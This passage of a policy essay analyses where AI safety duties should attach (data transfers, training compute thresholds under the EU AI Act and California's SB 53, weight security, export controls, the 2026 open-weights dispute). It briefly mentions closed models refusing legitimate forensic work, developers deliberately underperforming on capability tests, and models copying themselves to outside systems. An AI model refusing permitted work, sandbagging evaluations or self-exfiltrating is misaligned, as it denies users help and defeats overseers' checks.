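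The third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of 2023, has survived so far. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it and lost on 3 September 2025. *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), reports that the court found the United States ensured adequate protection on the date of the Commission's decision. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, disputes the court's choice of date. It argues that earlier case law required judges to look at the situation when the case reached them, by which time the United States had a new administration.

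Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds, including the independence of the American review court that hears Europeans' complaints and the bulk collection of data without prior authorisation. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the CJEU had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

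On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces the framework against companies, without giving a reason. Schrems's organisation noyb, in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), counts 259 references to that agency in the European Commission's decision and argues that the whole framework has collapsed. At the conference Duball covered, American and European officials said the ruling does not threaten the framework. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was worried enough to ask the European Commission in July to review it.

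In all these cases, protection follows the data because EU law puts a duty on whoever sends it. The exporter is responsible for conditions at the destination and must stop sending data if they get worse. A similar rule for model weights would require a developer to check the security of a foreign data centre, and the powers of the government there, before sending a copy. Such a rule would be sensible and, like export control, would regulate the transfer.

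Stopping exports works less well for model weights than for personal data. Users produce new personal data every day, so stopping exports still protects what they produce afterwards, but weights need to be copied abroad only once. Enforcement was also slow. Safe Harbour lasted fifteen years before the court annulled it. Schrems complained in June 2013, and the Irish regulator did not order Meta, Facebook's parent, to suspend its transfers until May 2023. The regulator also fined Meta €1.2 billion and told it to stop storing in the United States the European data it had already sent there unlawfully. Meta could have deleted its own copies, but an order like this would not reach copies that somebody else had taken in the meantime.

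### How far an order reaches

A court with power over a company must still decide where in the world the company has to comply. Google and CNIL, the French data protection authority, disagreed about this. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. CNIL wanted Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide, but Google removed them only from its European versions. CNIL fined it €100,000, according to Service-Public.fr, the French government's information site.

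The CJEU sided mostly with Google in *Case C-507/17* (2019), usually called *Google v. CNIL*. It held that EU law required Google to remove links from the versions of its search engine for all member states, but not from every version worldwide. Google also had to take measures to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from finding the links through other versions.

Although the court did not require worldwide removal, it accepted that the EU legislature could impose such a duty, because a search made outside the Union can have immediate and substantial effects on a person whose life is centred inside it. But the legislature had not clearly done so, and many countries either do not recognise a right to have links removed or balance it differently against freedom of information. The court also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the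 rights involved. France's highest administrative court nevertheless annulled CNIL's sanction in 2020, because no French statute provided for such orders.

So a legislature that wants a duty to apply worldwide should say so, and it would have good reason to do this for catastrophic risk. If a regulator ordered the invented company to withdraw a dangerous model only from Europe, the user in Brazil would keep access, and a pathogen released in Brazil could reach Europe within days. The main argument for restraint is that states sincerely disagree about what should be restricted, such as whether an old newspaper story should stay easy to find. That argument is weaker here because hardly any government defends a right to expert help with a biological weapon.

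The standard of compliance would also have to be stricter, because preventing mass casualties means stopping the few people determined enough to get around a filter. When a filter only hides an embarrassing link, it's tolerable if a few people get around it, since most employers and neighbours won't.

### Keeping data at home

Some states avoid the question of foreign reach by requiring data to stay within their borders. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and finance must store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. They need a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extended the storage duty to companies that handle personal information above a set volume. Rules issued in March 2024 relaxed the export requirements,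 so a company outside critical infrastructure now generally needs the full security assessment for personal information only if it exports data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000.

Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An American company with a server in Shanghai could therefore face an American order to produce a file that Chinese law forbids it from handing over.

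A Russian law in force since September 2015 requires companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to keep it in databases in Russia. LinkedIn did not comply. It had no office in Russia, but Moscow courts held that the law applied because the site was aimed at Russian users. In November 2016 the communications regulator told internet providers to block the site. LinkedIn still declined to move its data and lost a market of several million members.

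Localisation gives a state easier access to data, because its police can go to a server in its own territory without asking another government. When Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud accounts in 2018 to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, it also moved the encryption keys to China, so Chinese authorities no longer had to go through American courts to obtain them. The state also gains leverage, since it can seize the equipment or threaten the people who run it.

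Storing data in a country may not give its government a representative of the company there to whom it can address orders, because a foreign company can rent space from a local host and keep every decision-maker abroad. Russia evidently found this a problem, because in 2021 it passed a separate law requiring large foreign internet companies to open an office there.

In the LinkedIn case, Russia had no server to seize and no employee to summon. Its only power over the company was what Svantesson calls market sovereignty, and that was not enough to make LinkedIn comply.

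A local copy also does not give the state exclusive control. Unless the law forbids it, the company can keep another copy elsewhere, and an American company may still have to give the local one to American authorities under the CLOUD Act. If the data is encrypted and the keys are abroad, local police cannot read it. Users can also be in a different country from the server, so some governments want rules on remote access to data centres as well.

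Localisation could make weights easier to steal. If twenty countries each required a developer to keep a copy on their territory, thieves could get the weights by breaching any one of twenty sites. A rule that forbade copies outside a single secure site would make more sense, but it would leave all the other countries without access or leverage.

### What weights lack

Personal data are about someone, which gives the law a lasting connection to the data even when they move to another country. Schrems's profile was still about an Austrian when Facebook stored it in the United States, so there was a reason for EU law to keep applying to it. Model weights have an owner but are not about anyone in the same way. The European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so weights may retain traces of identifiable people. But those are the people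 in the training data, while the people the model endangers could live anywhere.

The people whose data is held also do much of the work of enforcing data protection law. Schrems knew that Facebook held his data and spent years in court over it, and people who want links removed send Google a request. But nobody receives notice when a company leaves a model's weights on a poorly guarded server, and people who might be harmed later have no record about themselves to ask about. A safety duty on weights therefore needs a regulator that looks for violations itself, or at least a company that has to report.

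Partial protection is also less useful for weights than for personal data. A company that protects 99 of every 100 customer records has spared most of its customers, but a thief who steals just one of a developer's 100 copies of the weights has the whole model. Splitting up the weights helps because half of a model's weights will not normally run, whereas someone who steals half an email archive can read half the emails. A developer can therefore make theft harder by storing the pieces at several sites under separate keys, though this also makes it nearly impossible to say where the weights are.

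The cases support basing any duty to protect weights on control rather than location, provided the duty applies while the developer still has every copy. Location still has one advantage, because officers can seize a machine only where it is. American courts could fine a Californian company that ignored an order to delete a copy of the weights stored in Ireland, but only the Irish police could unplug the server.

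## Training as the anchor

A model's weights are easy to move, but producing them takes months on tens of thousands of chips. That makes training an attractive stage for imposing safety duties. Legislators do not want to burden every student who trains a small model, so they apply the duties only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold.

### The thresholds in force

The EU uses two thresholds. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is typical for a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and a large amount of training data. Because compute depends on both size and data, a model with only 600 million parameters in the Commission's sample passed the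 threshold. It had trained on 36 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A model six times as large fell short because it had trained on only 3.3 trillion.

The criterion is only indicative. A model that does nothing except transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

The threshold that matters for catastrophic risk is 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider then has to assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Because developers book their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total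 compute before the large pre-training run. A notification can therefore fall due before training is complete.

A provider can contest the presumption, but it has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider is not allowed to argue that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

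Under the one-third rule, outsiders who modify a model and cannot find out its original training compute use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

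California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. It counts compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. The count also includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

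The wording seems to exclude most outside modifiers, because someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model has not personally used 10^26 operations and does not intend to. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would also have covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 had already used the 10^26 figure. It required developers to report the results of their safety tests on models above that threshold. The order also set a separate threshold for data centres, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

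### How long a run takes to cross them

Suppose that the invented company's model has a trillion parameters (10^12) and trains on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13). For a standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission's guidelines give an approximate formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameters should change. Training this model therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

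The guidelines also let a developer calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If the company uses 50,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40% of that peak, it performs 2 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, the run takes 6 million seconds, or about 69 days.

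| Operations completed | Time since the run began |
|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose model) | 83 minutes |
| 10^25 (EU, presumed systemic risk) | 6 days |
| 10^26 (SB 53, frontier model) | 58 days |
| 1.2 × 10^26 (end of the run) | 69 days |

These times are why the words "initiated" and "intends" matter in SB 53. If the duties began only once the company had performed 10^26 operations, the model would already be five-sixths trained.

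The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure for this model could be between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^26. That whole range is far above the European threshold, but the Californian threshold falls inside it. SB 53's definitions include no margin of error, so a company planning a run of this size would be wise to assume that the law covers it.

### Capability added after training

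Caputo explains that regulators settled on pre-training because it required scarce resources they could track and only a few companies could afford it. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", which let them roughly forecast a model's performance from the amount of data and compute. The case for anchoring duties to training therefore depends on four premises: training creates the dangerous capability, few companies can do it, outsiders can see it, and it comes before every path to catastrophe.

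There is good evidence that training creates capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, regards training compute as a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. But developers and users can add capability after training, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues. They can use more compute at inference by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. They can also build the model into an agent with tools and memory, or compress its abilities into a smaller model that runs on consumer hardware.

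Ansari suggests that extra inference might allow a model trained with 10^24 operations to match one trained with 10^26. These figures are illustrative, and the real ratio surely varies a great deal between tasks. But extra inference on a single dangerous problem takes little compute compared with training. A model with 100 billion parameters performs very roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If a user had it make 10,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, the total would be about 2 × 10^20 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Neither the EU nor California would count any of this toward the model's training compute.

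Ansari concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is now false at the frontier. That is right if it means that nobody can infer a model's abilities from its training compute alone. But what a model can do with more inference still depends on its training. A weak language model from 2019 would not design a working pathogen however long it ran. The objection therefore weakens the case for a specific compute threshold much more than the case for attaching duties to training. A legislator could keep training as the anchor, lower the threshold, and require the developer to test the model with the tools and extra inference that a determined user would give it.

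Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, is a more awkward case. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's compute total need not include the compute used to train the larger model, but it does include the compute used to generate any training text that is not public.

Suppose the invented company's model writes a trillion tokens of private text for a student with 100 billion parameters, which also trains on nine trillion tokens from elsewhere. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations and writing the text takes 2 × 10^24. The total of 8 × 10^24 is below the systemic-risk threshold, although the student has learned from a model at twelve times that threshold. The Commission could still designate the student as a systemic-risk model. SB 53's definition of a frontier model includes no comparable power and does not mention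 distillation.

Modification can also stay far below the thresholds. Training the company's trillion-parameter model on another two billion tokens, plenty of text on one subject, would take about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. A thousand of the same chips would finish in just over eight hours. In the EU, the modifier would become a provider only above 4 × 10^25 operations, more than three thousand times as much.

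This gap matters most for open-weight models. Lowering the one-third threshold would help only with modifiers who obey the law, and it would also cover many harmless businesses that adapt models for their own customers. It seems more promising to require the original developer to test, before releasing the model, how easily others could modify it to cause harm.

### How many developers the thresholds cover

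The premise that few companies can train a dangerous model was clearly true when legislators wrote these laws. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it identified only seven developers known to have enough hardware to warrant an exhaustive check: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It examined others more briefly. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, with data up to 2025, counts only three models at 10^26, including ones from OpenAI and xAI.

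Those counts are out of date. In April 2026 the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold within months. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. One company can train many models, so there will be fewer developers than models.

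The lower threshold of 10^23 already covered a much more varied group of models. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found 81 models above it in 2024, up from 11 in 2020. Almost half had downloadable weights.

The number of models covered grows because the thresholds are fixed and training runs keep getting larger. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's companion paper on chips, the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold set at the frontier would soon cover models well behind the most advanced ones.

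France and Germany have pressed the Commission to raise the threshold, partly to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can do this without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to a change. The version of Article 51 consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

Whether the compute threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, it has to rise with them. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says this is not a fixed level of ability. But the amount of help a person needs to make a biological weapon doesn't increase when a better model comes out. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same dangerous ability with less compute,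 so a threshold meant to track danger would have to fall. Raising it to keep the number of regulated companies small could exempt the first models to become dangerous.

The California Legislature recognised part of this problem in SB 53, where it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. For now, the Department of Technology recommends any changes to the definitions once a year, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the legislature would have to act on them.

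People who want international limits on AI also disagree about the compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. Three would regulate or ban training from 10^25 operations. The fourth, Scher's, would regulate it from 10^22 and ban it above 10^24, with a separate ban at 10^23 for training done after the pre-training run. That separate limit deals more directly with fine-tuning than the EU's fraction does. Whether a rule covers only a few developers also depends on the threshold, because a great many universities and start-ups can perform 10^22 operations.

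### What outsiders can see

A data centre with 50,000 advanced chips is difficult to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that frontier training sites are so large, and use so much electricity, that governments can find them with satellite images and power grid monitoring. This is an advantage of attaching duties to training rather than to weights, which fit on a few disks.

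But a satellite cannot show what the chips are doing. The same building could be used to train one model above the threshold, train ten below it, or answer customers' questions. Regulators get the actual compute figure from the developer. Ansari's companion paper finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that figure or to discover undisclosed training runs. In November 2026, several civil-society groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

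Some checking should be possible without new technology. If the invented company rents its chips, the owners of the data centres in Texas and Norway know how many it used and for how long. They may not know how efficiently it used them, but they can calculate a ceiling by assuming full speed. For this run the ceiling would be 3 × 10^26 operations, two and a half times the true figure. That would be enough to expose a company that had reported 10^24, but not to settle whether a run had reached 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26. If a company owns its data centres, no outside owner has these records, although its electricity bills could still provide some evidence.

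Distributed training is a larger threat to visibility. In the invented case, the company splits its run between two sites, both big enough to notice, but newer methods may let developers spread a frontier run over many small clusters connected by the internet. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. The last two would be intrusive or possible to evade.

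*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends combining rules on models with a duty to register clusters above a certain speed or amount of memory. The effect would depend heavily on how strict the register is. Scher's proposal would regulate clusters faster than 16 H100s. To complete the hypothetical run in 69 days without registering, a developer would need more than 3,000 separate clusters, and probably more because distant machines work together less efficiently. A government or perhaps a criminal network might manage that, but an ordinary company with investors and staff almost certainly would not try.

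### Before every path, with one main addressee

The strongest of the four premises is that training comes before every path to catastrophe, since nobody can misuse, steal, modify or lose control of a model that does not exist. A duty that begins when training starts is already in force when staff first use a partly trained version and when the model can first be stolen.

Ansari says the existing regimes impose duties once the training run is complete. This is wrong for SB 53, which only requires that the developer has started the run, and the EU's notification can also come earlier. The difference matters especially for loss of control, because a model could cause trouble inside the company before its training ends.

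Starting duties when training begins limits what the law can usefully demand. On the first day of a 69-day training run, the model can do nothing, and even its developer can only forecast what it will be able to do at the end. The developer can estimate the compute, notify a regulator, secure the building, and decide in advance which test results would make it stop, but it cannot evaluate abilities that do not yet exist. The Commission handles this by expecting assessment throughout a model's lifecycle, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions. Before deployment, SB 53 relies on the developer's framework and summaries of risk from internal use.

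In the EU, the early start also depends on whether the company plans to market the model. The guidelines refer to companies training a model "with a view to placing it on the market", so the Commission would have difficulty demanding a notification from a company that intended to keep its model to itself. California avoids this problem because its definition requires only training.

Attaching duties to training also places them mainly on the developer, which can do something about all four paths, though it can address theft and harmful modification only before they happen. A training rule imposes no duties on a thief who runs the stolen file, because the thief hasn't trained anything. It usually doesn't cover someone who modifies a model either, because most modifications involve too little training to count.

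### Thresholds as a first filter

Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps. Heim and Koessler, among others, defend well-designed thresholds. Hooker argues that compute thresholds are poor proxies for risk and that governments should avoid them. Others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk, such as evaluation results.

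A law could instead define the covered models by what they can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does this for its own purposes, counting a model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of benchmarks. It cites pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong. A capability definition is closer to what people care about, but nobody can apply it with confidence until the model exists, whereas a company knows its compute budget before training starts. A developer might also influence the result by deliberately doing badly on the tests.

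Despite his objections, Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful way to identify models that may be highly capable. He thinks they are necessary but insufficient. This is the most persuasive position, and it affects where the threshold should be set and what should follow from crossing it.

If a filter covers a harmless model, the developer writes a notification and runs some tests. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because no duty applies until somebody notices. The threshold should therefore be fairly low, and the duties that begin there should be light, with heavier ones depending on what the tests find. A well-staffed regulator could handle even 306 models by the end of 2028, the top of Kumar and Manning's range, if most of them required only a short file.

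The EU's design is close to this. Its threshold creates a presumption that a provider can rebut, and regulators can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. But full systemic-risk duties apply as soon as a model passes the threshold, which gives companies and governments a reason to push for a higher one. SB 53 has a higher threshold and no designation, which makes it simpler and easier to predict, but a distilled model with dangerous abilities could remain uncovered until the legislature changed the definition.

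### Where the training happens

A law can use training as the event that starts a duty, wherever the training happens. Alternatively, it can use the place of training as the territorial link that gives a state authority over the matter. The choice greatly affects how easily a company can avoid the law.

The invented company trains its model in Texas and Norway, so a Californian statute that covered only training in California would not apply to it. SB 53 defines a frontier developer without regard to where the computers are, so the company qualifies even though it trained nothing in its home state. It would still qualify if it moved its next run from Texas to Singapore. It might have a better chance of falling outside the definition if a foreign subsidiary did the training, because the definition refers to the person who trained the model and counts affiliates only towards the revenue test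 for large developers.

Copyright law shows what can happen when the place of training determines which law applies. Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying done there, and training usually involves copying huge numbers of protected works. In the EU, authors and publishers can opt out of most commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Singapore lets anyone with lawful access copy works for computational analysis, and rightsholders cannot opt out. A developer therefore has a reason to do its copying in Singapore if it wants to use works whose owners have opted out in the EU. The place of training also mattered in a London case, where Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

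The EU tried to remove this incentive in the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. Under the European Commission's *Recital 106*, any provider that places a model on the Union market should meet this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) says the purpose is to prevent regulatory arbitrage, or moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. So the duty concerns training, but a company becomes subject to it by deciding to sell in Europe.

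Lawyers dispute whether this works. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, calls the reach of the copyright provisions one of the most prominent issues and notes that most of these provisions relate to the training stage. A recital cannot create a duty by itself. The binding article requires developers to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a developer could argue that copying in Singapore does not break that law.

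This difficulty is largely specific to copyright, because the AI Act relies on copyright law, which is territorial. A safety duty need not rely on territorial law, so the EU could require every provider to show that it had assessed a model's risks before and during training, wherever the training happened. A provider that trained its model in Singapore could not object that only Singaporean law covered the model's risks.

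A rule tied to market entry works poorly for precautions that a company should have taken months earlier. If the invented company trained its model at an unsecured site and only later decided to sell in Europe, a regulator could refuse the model or demand extra tests, but the company could not go back and secure the site during training. The Commission has accepted a similar limit by not requiring providers to retrain models that were on the market before August 2025 where retraining is impossible. The rule works best for companies that know from the start that they will want European customers, as most large developers do.

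The place of training still matters for enforcement. While a model is being trained in Texas, officials there could inspect the site or order its owner to cut the power, but officials in Brussels could do neither. The company could move later runs, though it would have to find tens of thousands of chips elsewhere and accept the delay. Training is therefore harder to move than the finished weights, though easier to move than the research staff.

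## The weights as the anchor

The invented company's 69-day run produces a file containing a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the file takes up two terabytes and fits on one portable drive. Anyone with access could copy it to another continent in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

The law can attach three separate duties to a model's weights. A duty to guard them requires the company to stop others from taking or altering them. A duty not to transfer them forbids the company to give them to certain people or countries. A duty to assess them before publication requires the company to evaluate them before letting everyone download them. A company that guards its weights against theft could still break an export rule by selling a copy to a foreign army.

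Publishing the weights tends to end the other two duties. Once the weights are public they are no longer secret, and it makes little sense to require an export licence for a file that anyone can download. Most of the rules below therefore release a developer from guarding its weights, or from restricting their transfer, once it has published them.

### Guarding the weights

California's SB 53, the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and the EU's AI Act all require the largest developers to protect their models' weights, but differ in how much detail they specify.

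| | California | Illinois (from January 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Duty | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | Adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | Ensure adequate cybersecurity; the voluntary code lists measures |
| Outside check | None required | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Independent security reviews, under the code |
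| Report of a theft that has hurt nobody | Not required as a theft | Not required as a theft | Within five days for a serious breach, under the code |

The Californian duty mostly requires a developer to keep its own promises. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so a company with mediocre practices can comply by describing them honestly and following them.

In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee describes the Illinois duty as one to adopt safeguards. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the rules on the developer's framework, so a company that promised little might still pass. Even so, the audit improves on California's approach,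 because hardly anyone outside a company can otherwise tell how well it guards its model weights.

The AI Act requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the detail is in the code of practice. Developers that sign the code agree to specify which attackers they are defending against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They also agree to keep a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, limit who can access them, vet the staff who can, and protect against the model copying itself to outside systems. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims, and developers that do not sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

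The code exempts a model from these security measures if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, so the exemption saves pointless expense. But it also makes one company's security duty depend on another company's decision to publish. If a rival published the weights of a more capable model, the code would let a company stop guarding its own, even if its model was still ahead in some narrow and dangerous skill. Regulators would do better to compare the models' dangerous abilities one by one.

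A duty to guard the weights applies before any harm occurs, and it falls on someone who can carry it out. The company could, for example, cap outgoing traffic from the servers that store the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying two terabytes would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The duty should fall on whoever controls the weights, as the cases on foreign data suggest. It does not address misuse of a hosted model.

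### Restricting their transfer

The United States nearly imposed a general control on transfers of weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion rule). Most of it concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the export control list, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from close allies. An exception would probably have covered the invented company's copy in Ireland. The copy in Singapore might have needed a licence, even though the company was only sending the file to servers it used itself.

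The rule applied only to closed weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the entry excluded any model whose developer had "published" the weights, meaning made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. The rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open ones. The strongest models of the time were closed, and the rule would have restricted their sale abroad, so the essay goes too far when it calls the rule largely symbolic because of its exemptions. But the rule did create an odd incentive, because a developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one laboratory in India but not to post them publicly.

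The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, found that nothing had replaced it by August 2026 and concluded that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. Even without a general rule, however, the department can still send a named company a letter requiring it to get a licence, as it did in June 2026 when it restricted foreign nationals' access to two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the letter required a licence to export the models to any foreign person.

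More recent American measures concern chips. New rules restrict Chinese developers' access to data centres outside China, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). These rules make it harder to train a model but do not regulate the finished weights.

A transfer rule does fairly little to reduce catastrophic risk. It will not stop thieves, because they will not apply for a licence, and it does not cover people who misuse a hosted model, because they never receive the weights. It does stop a developer from selling a dangerous model to a buyer who would misuse it, and it can limit the number of foreign sites from which someone could steal a copy.

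### Publishing them

Publishing the weights is the only step in a model's life that nobody can reverse, because deleting the original doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines. Many of those people modify the model and share the result. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but this power would achieve very little against an open-weight model.

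The AI Act partly exempts open-source models. Providers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for the businesses that build on a model, but not if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Because the Act also counts a free download as making a model available on the market, a provider that gives away a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties as one that sells it. According to the preamble, information about a model is especially valuable before an open-source release, since compliance may be harder to secure afterwards.

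In California, a large developer's main duty before publishing a model's weights is disclosure. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk. Its framework must also explain how it uses such assessments to decide whether to deploy. The developer must follow its own framework, but the statute does not set a level of risk above which it must keep the weights private.

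### The American dispute of July 2026

Legislators have mostly avoided that question, and in July 2026 American companies argued about it in public. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the model's weights eleven days later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation. Some officials were also considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

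Nvidia, Meta, IBM and others objected in an open letter on 24 July. The longer list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google and OpenAI. The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a start-up run a good model without paying frontier-model prices or depending on one supplier. They admit that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. They add that closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

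Some evidence supports the signatories' point about defence. When someone broke into Hugging Face's systems, American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code. According to The Next Web, investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, for the forensic work, which covered more than 17,000 actions. This is only one case, and a developer of closed models could fix the problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less. But the investigators needed help at once, and the open model was the one available to them.

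Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a post Anthropic published on 27 July. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights as a category and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using open weights would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

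Both camps have money at stake, though either could still be right. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and would gain if open rivals faced restrictions. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) asks whether the companies that signed a letter in favour of open models genuinely support them, though these models compete with the main products of at least two signatories, Google and OpenAI.

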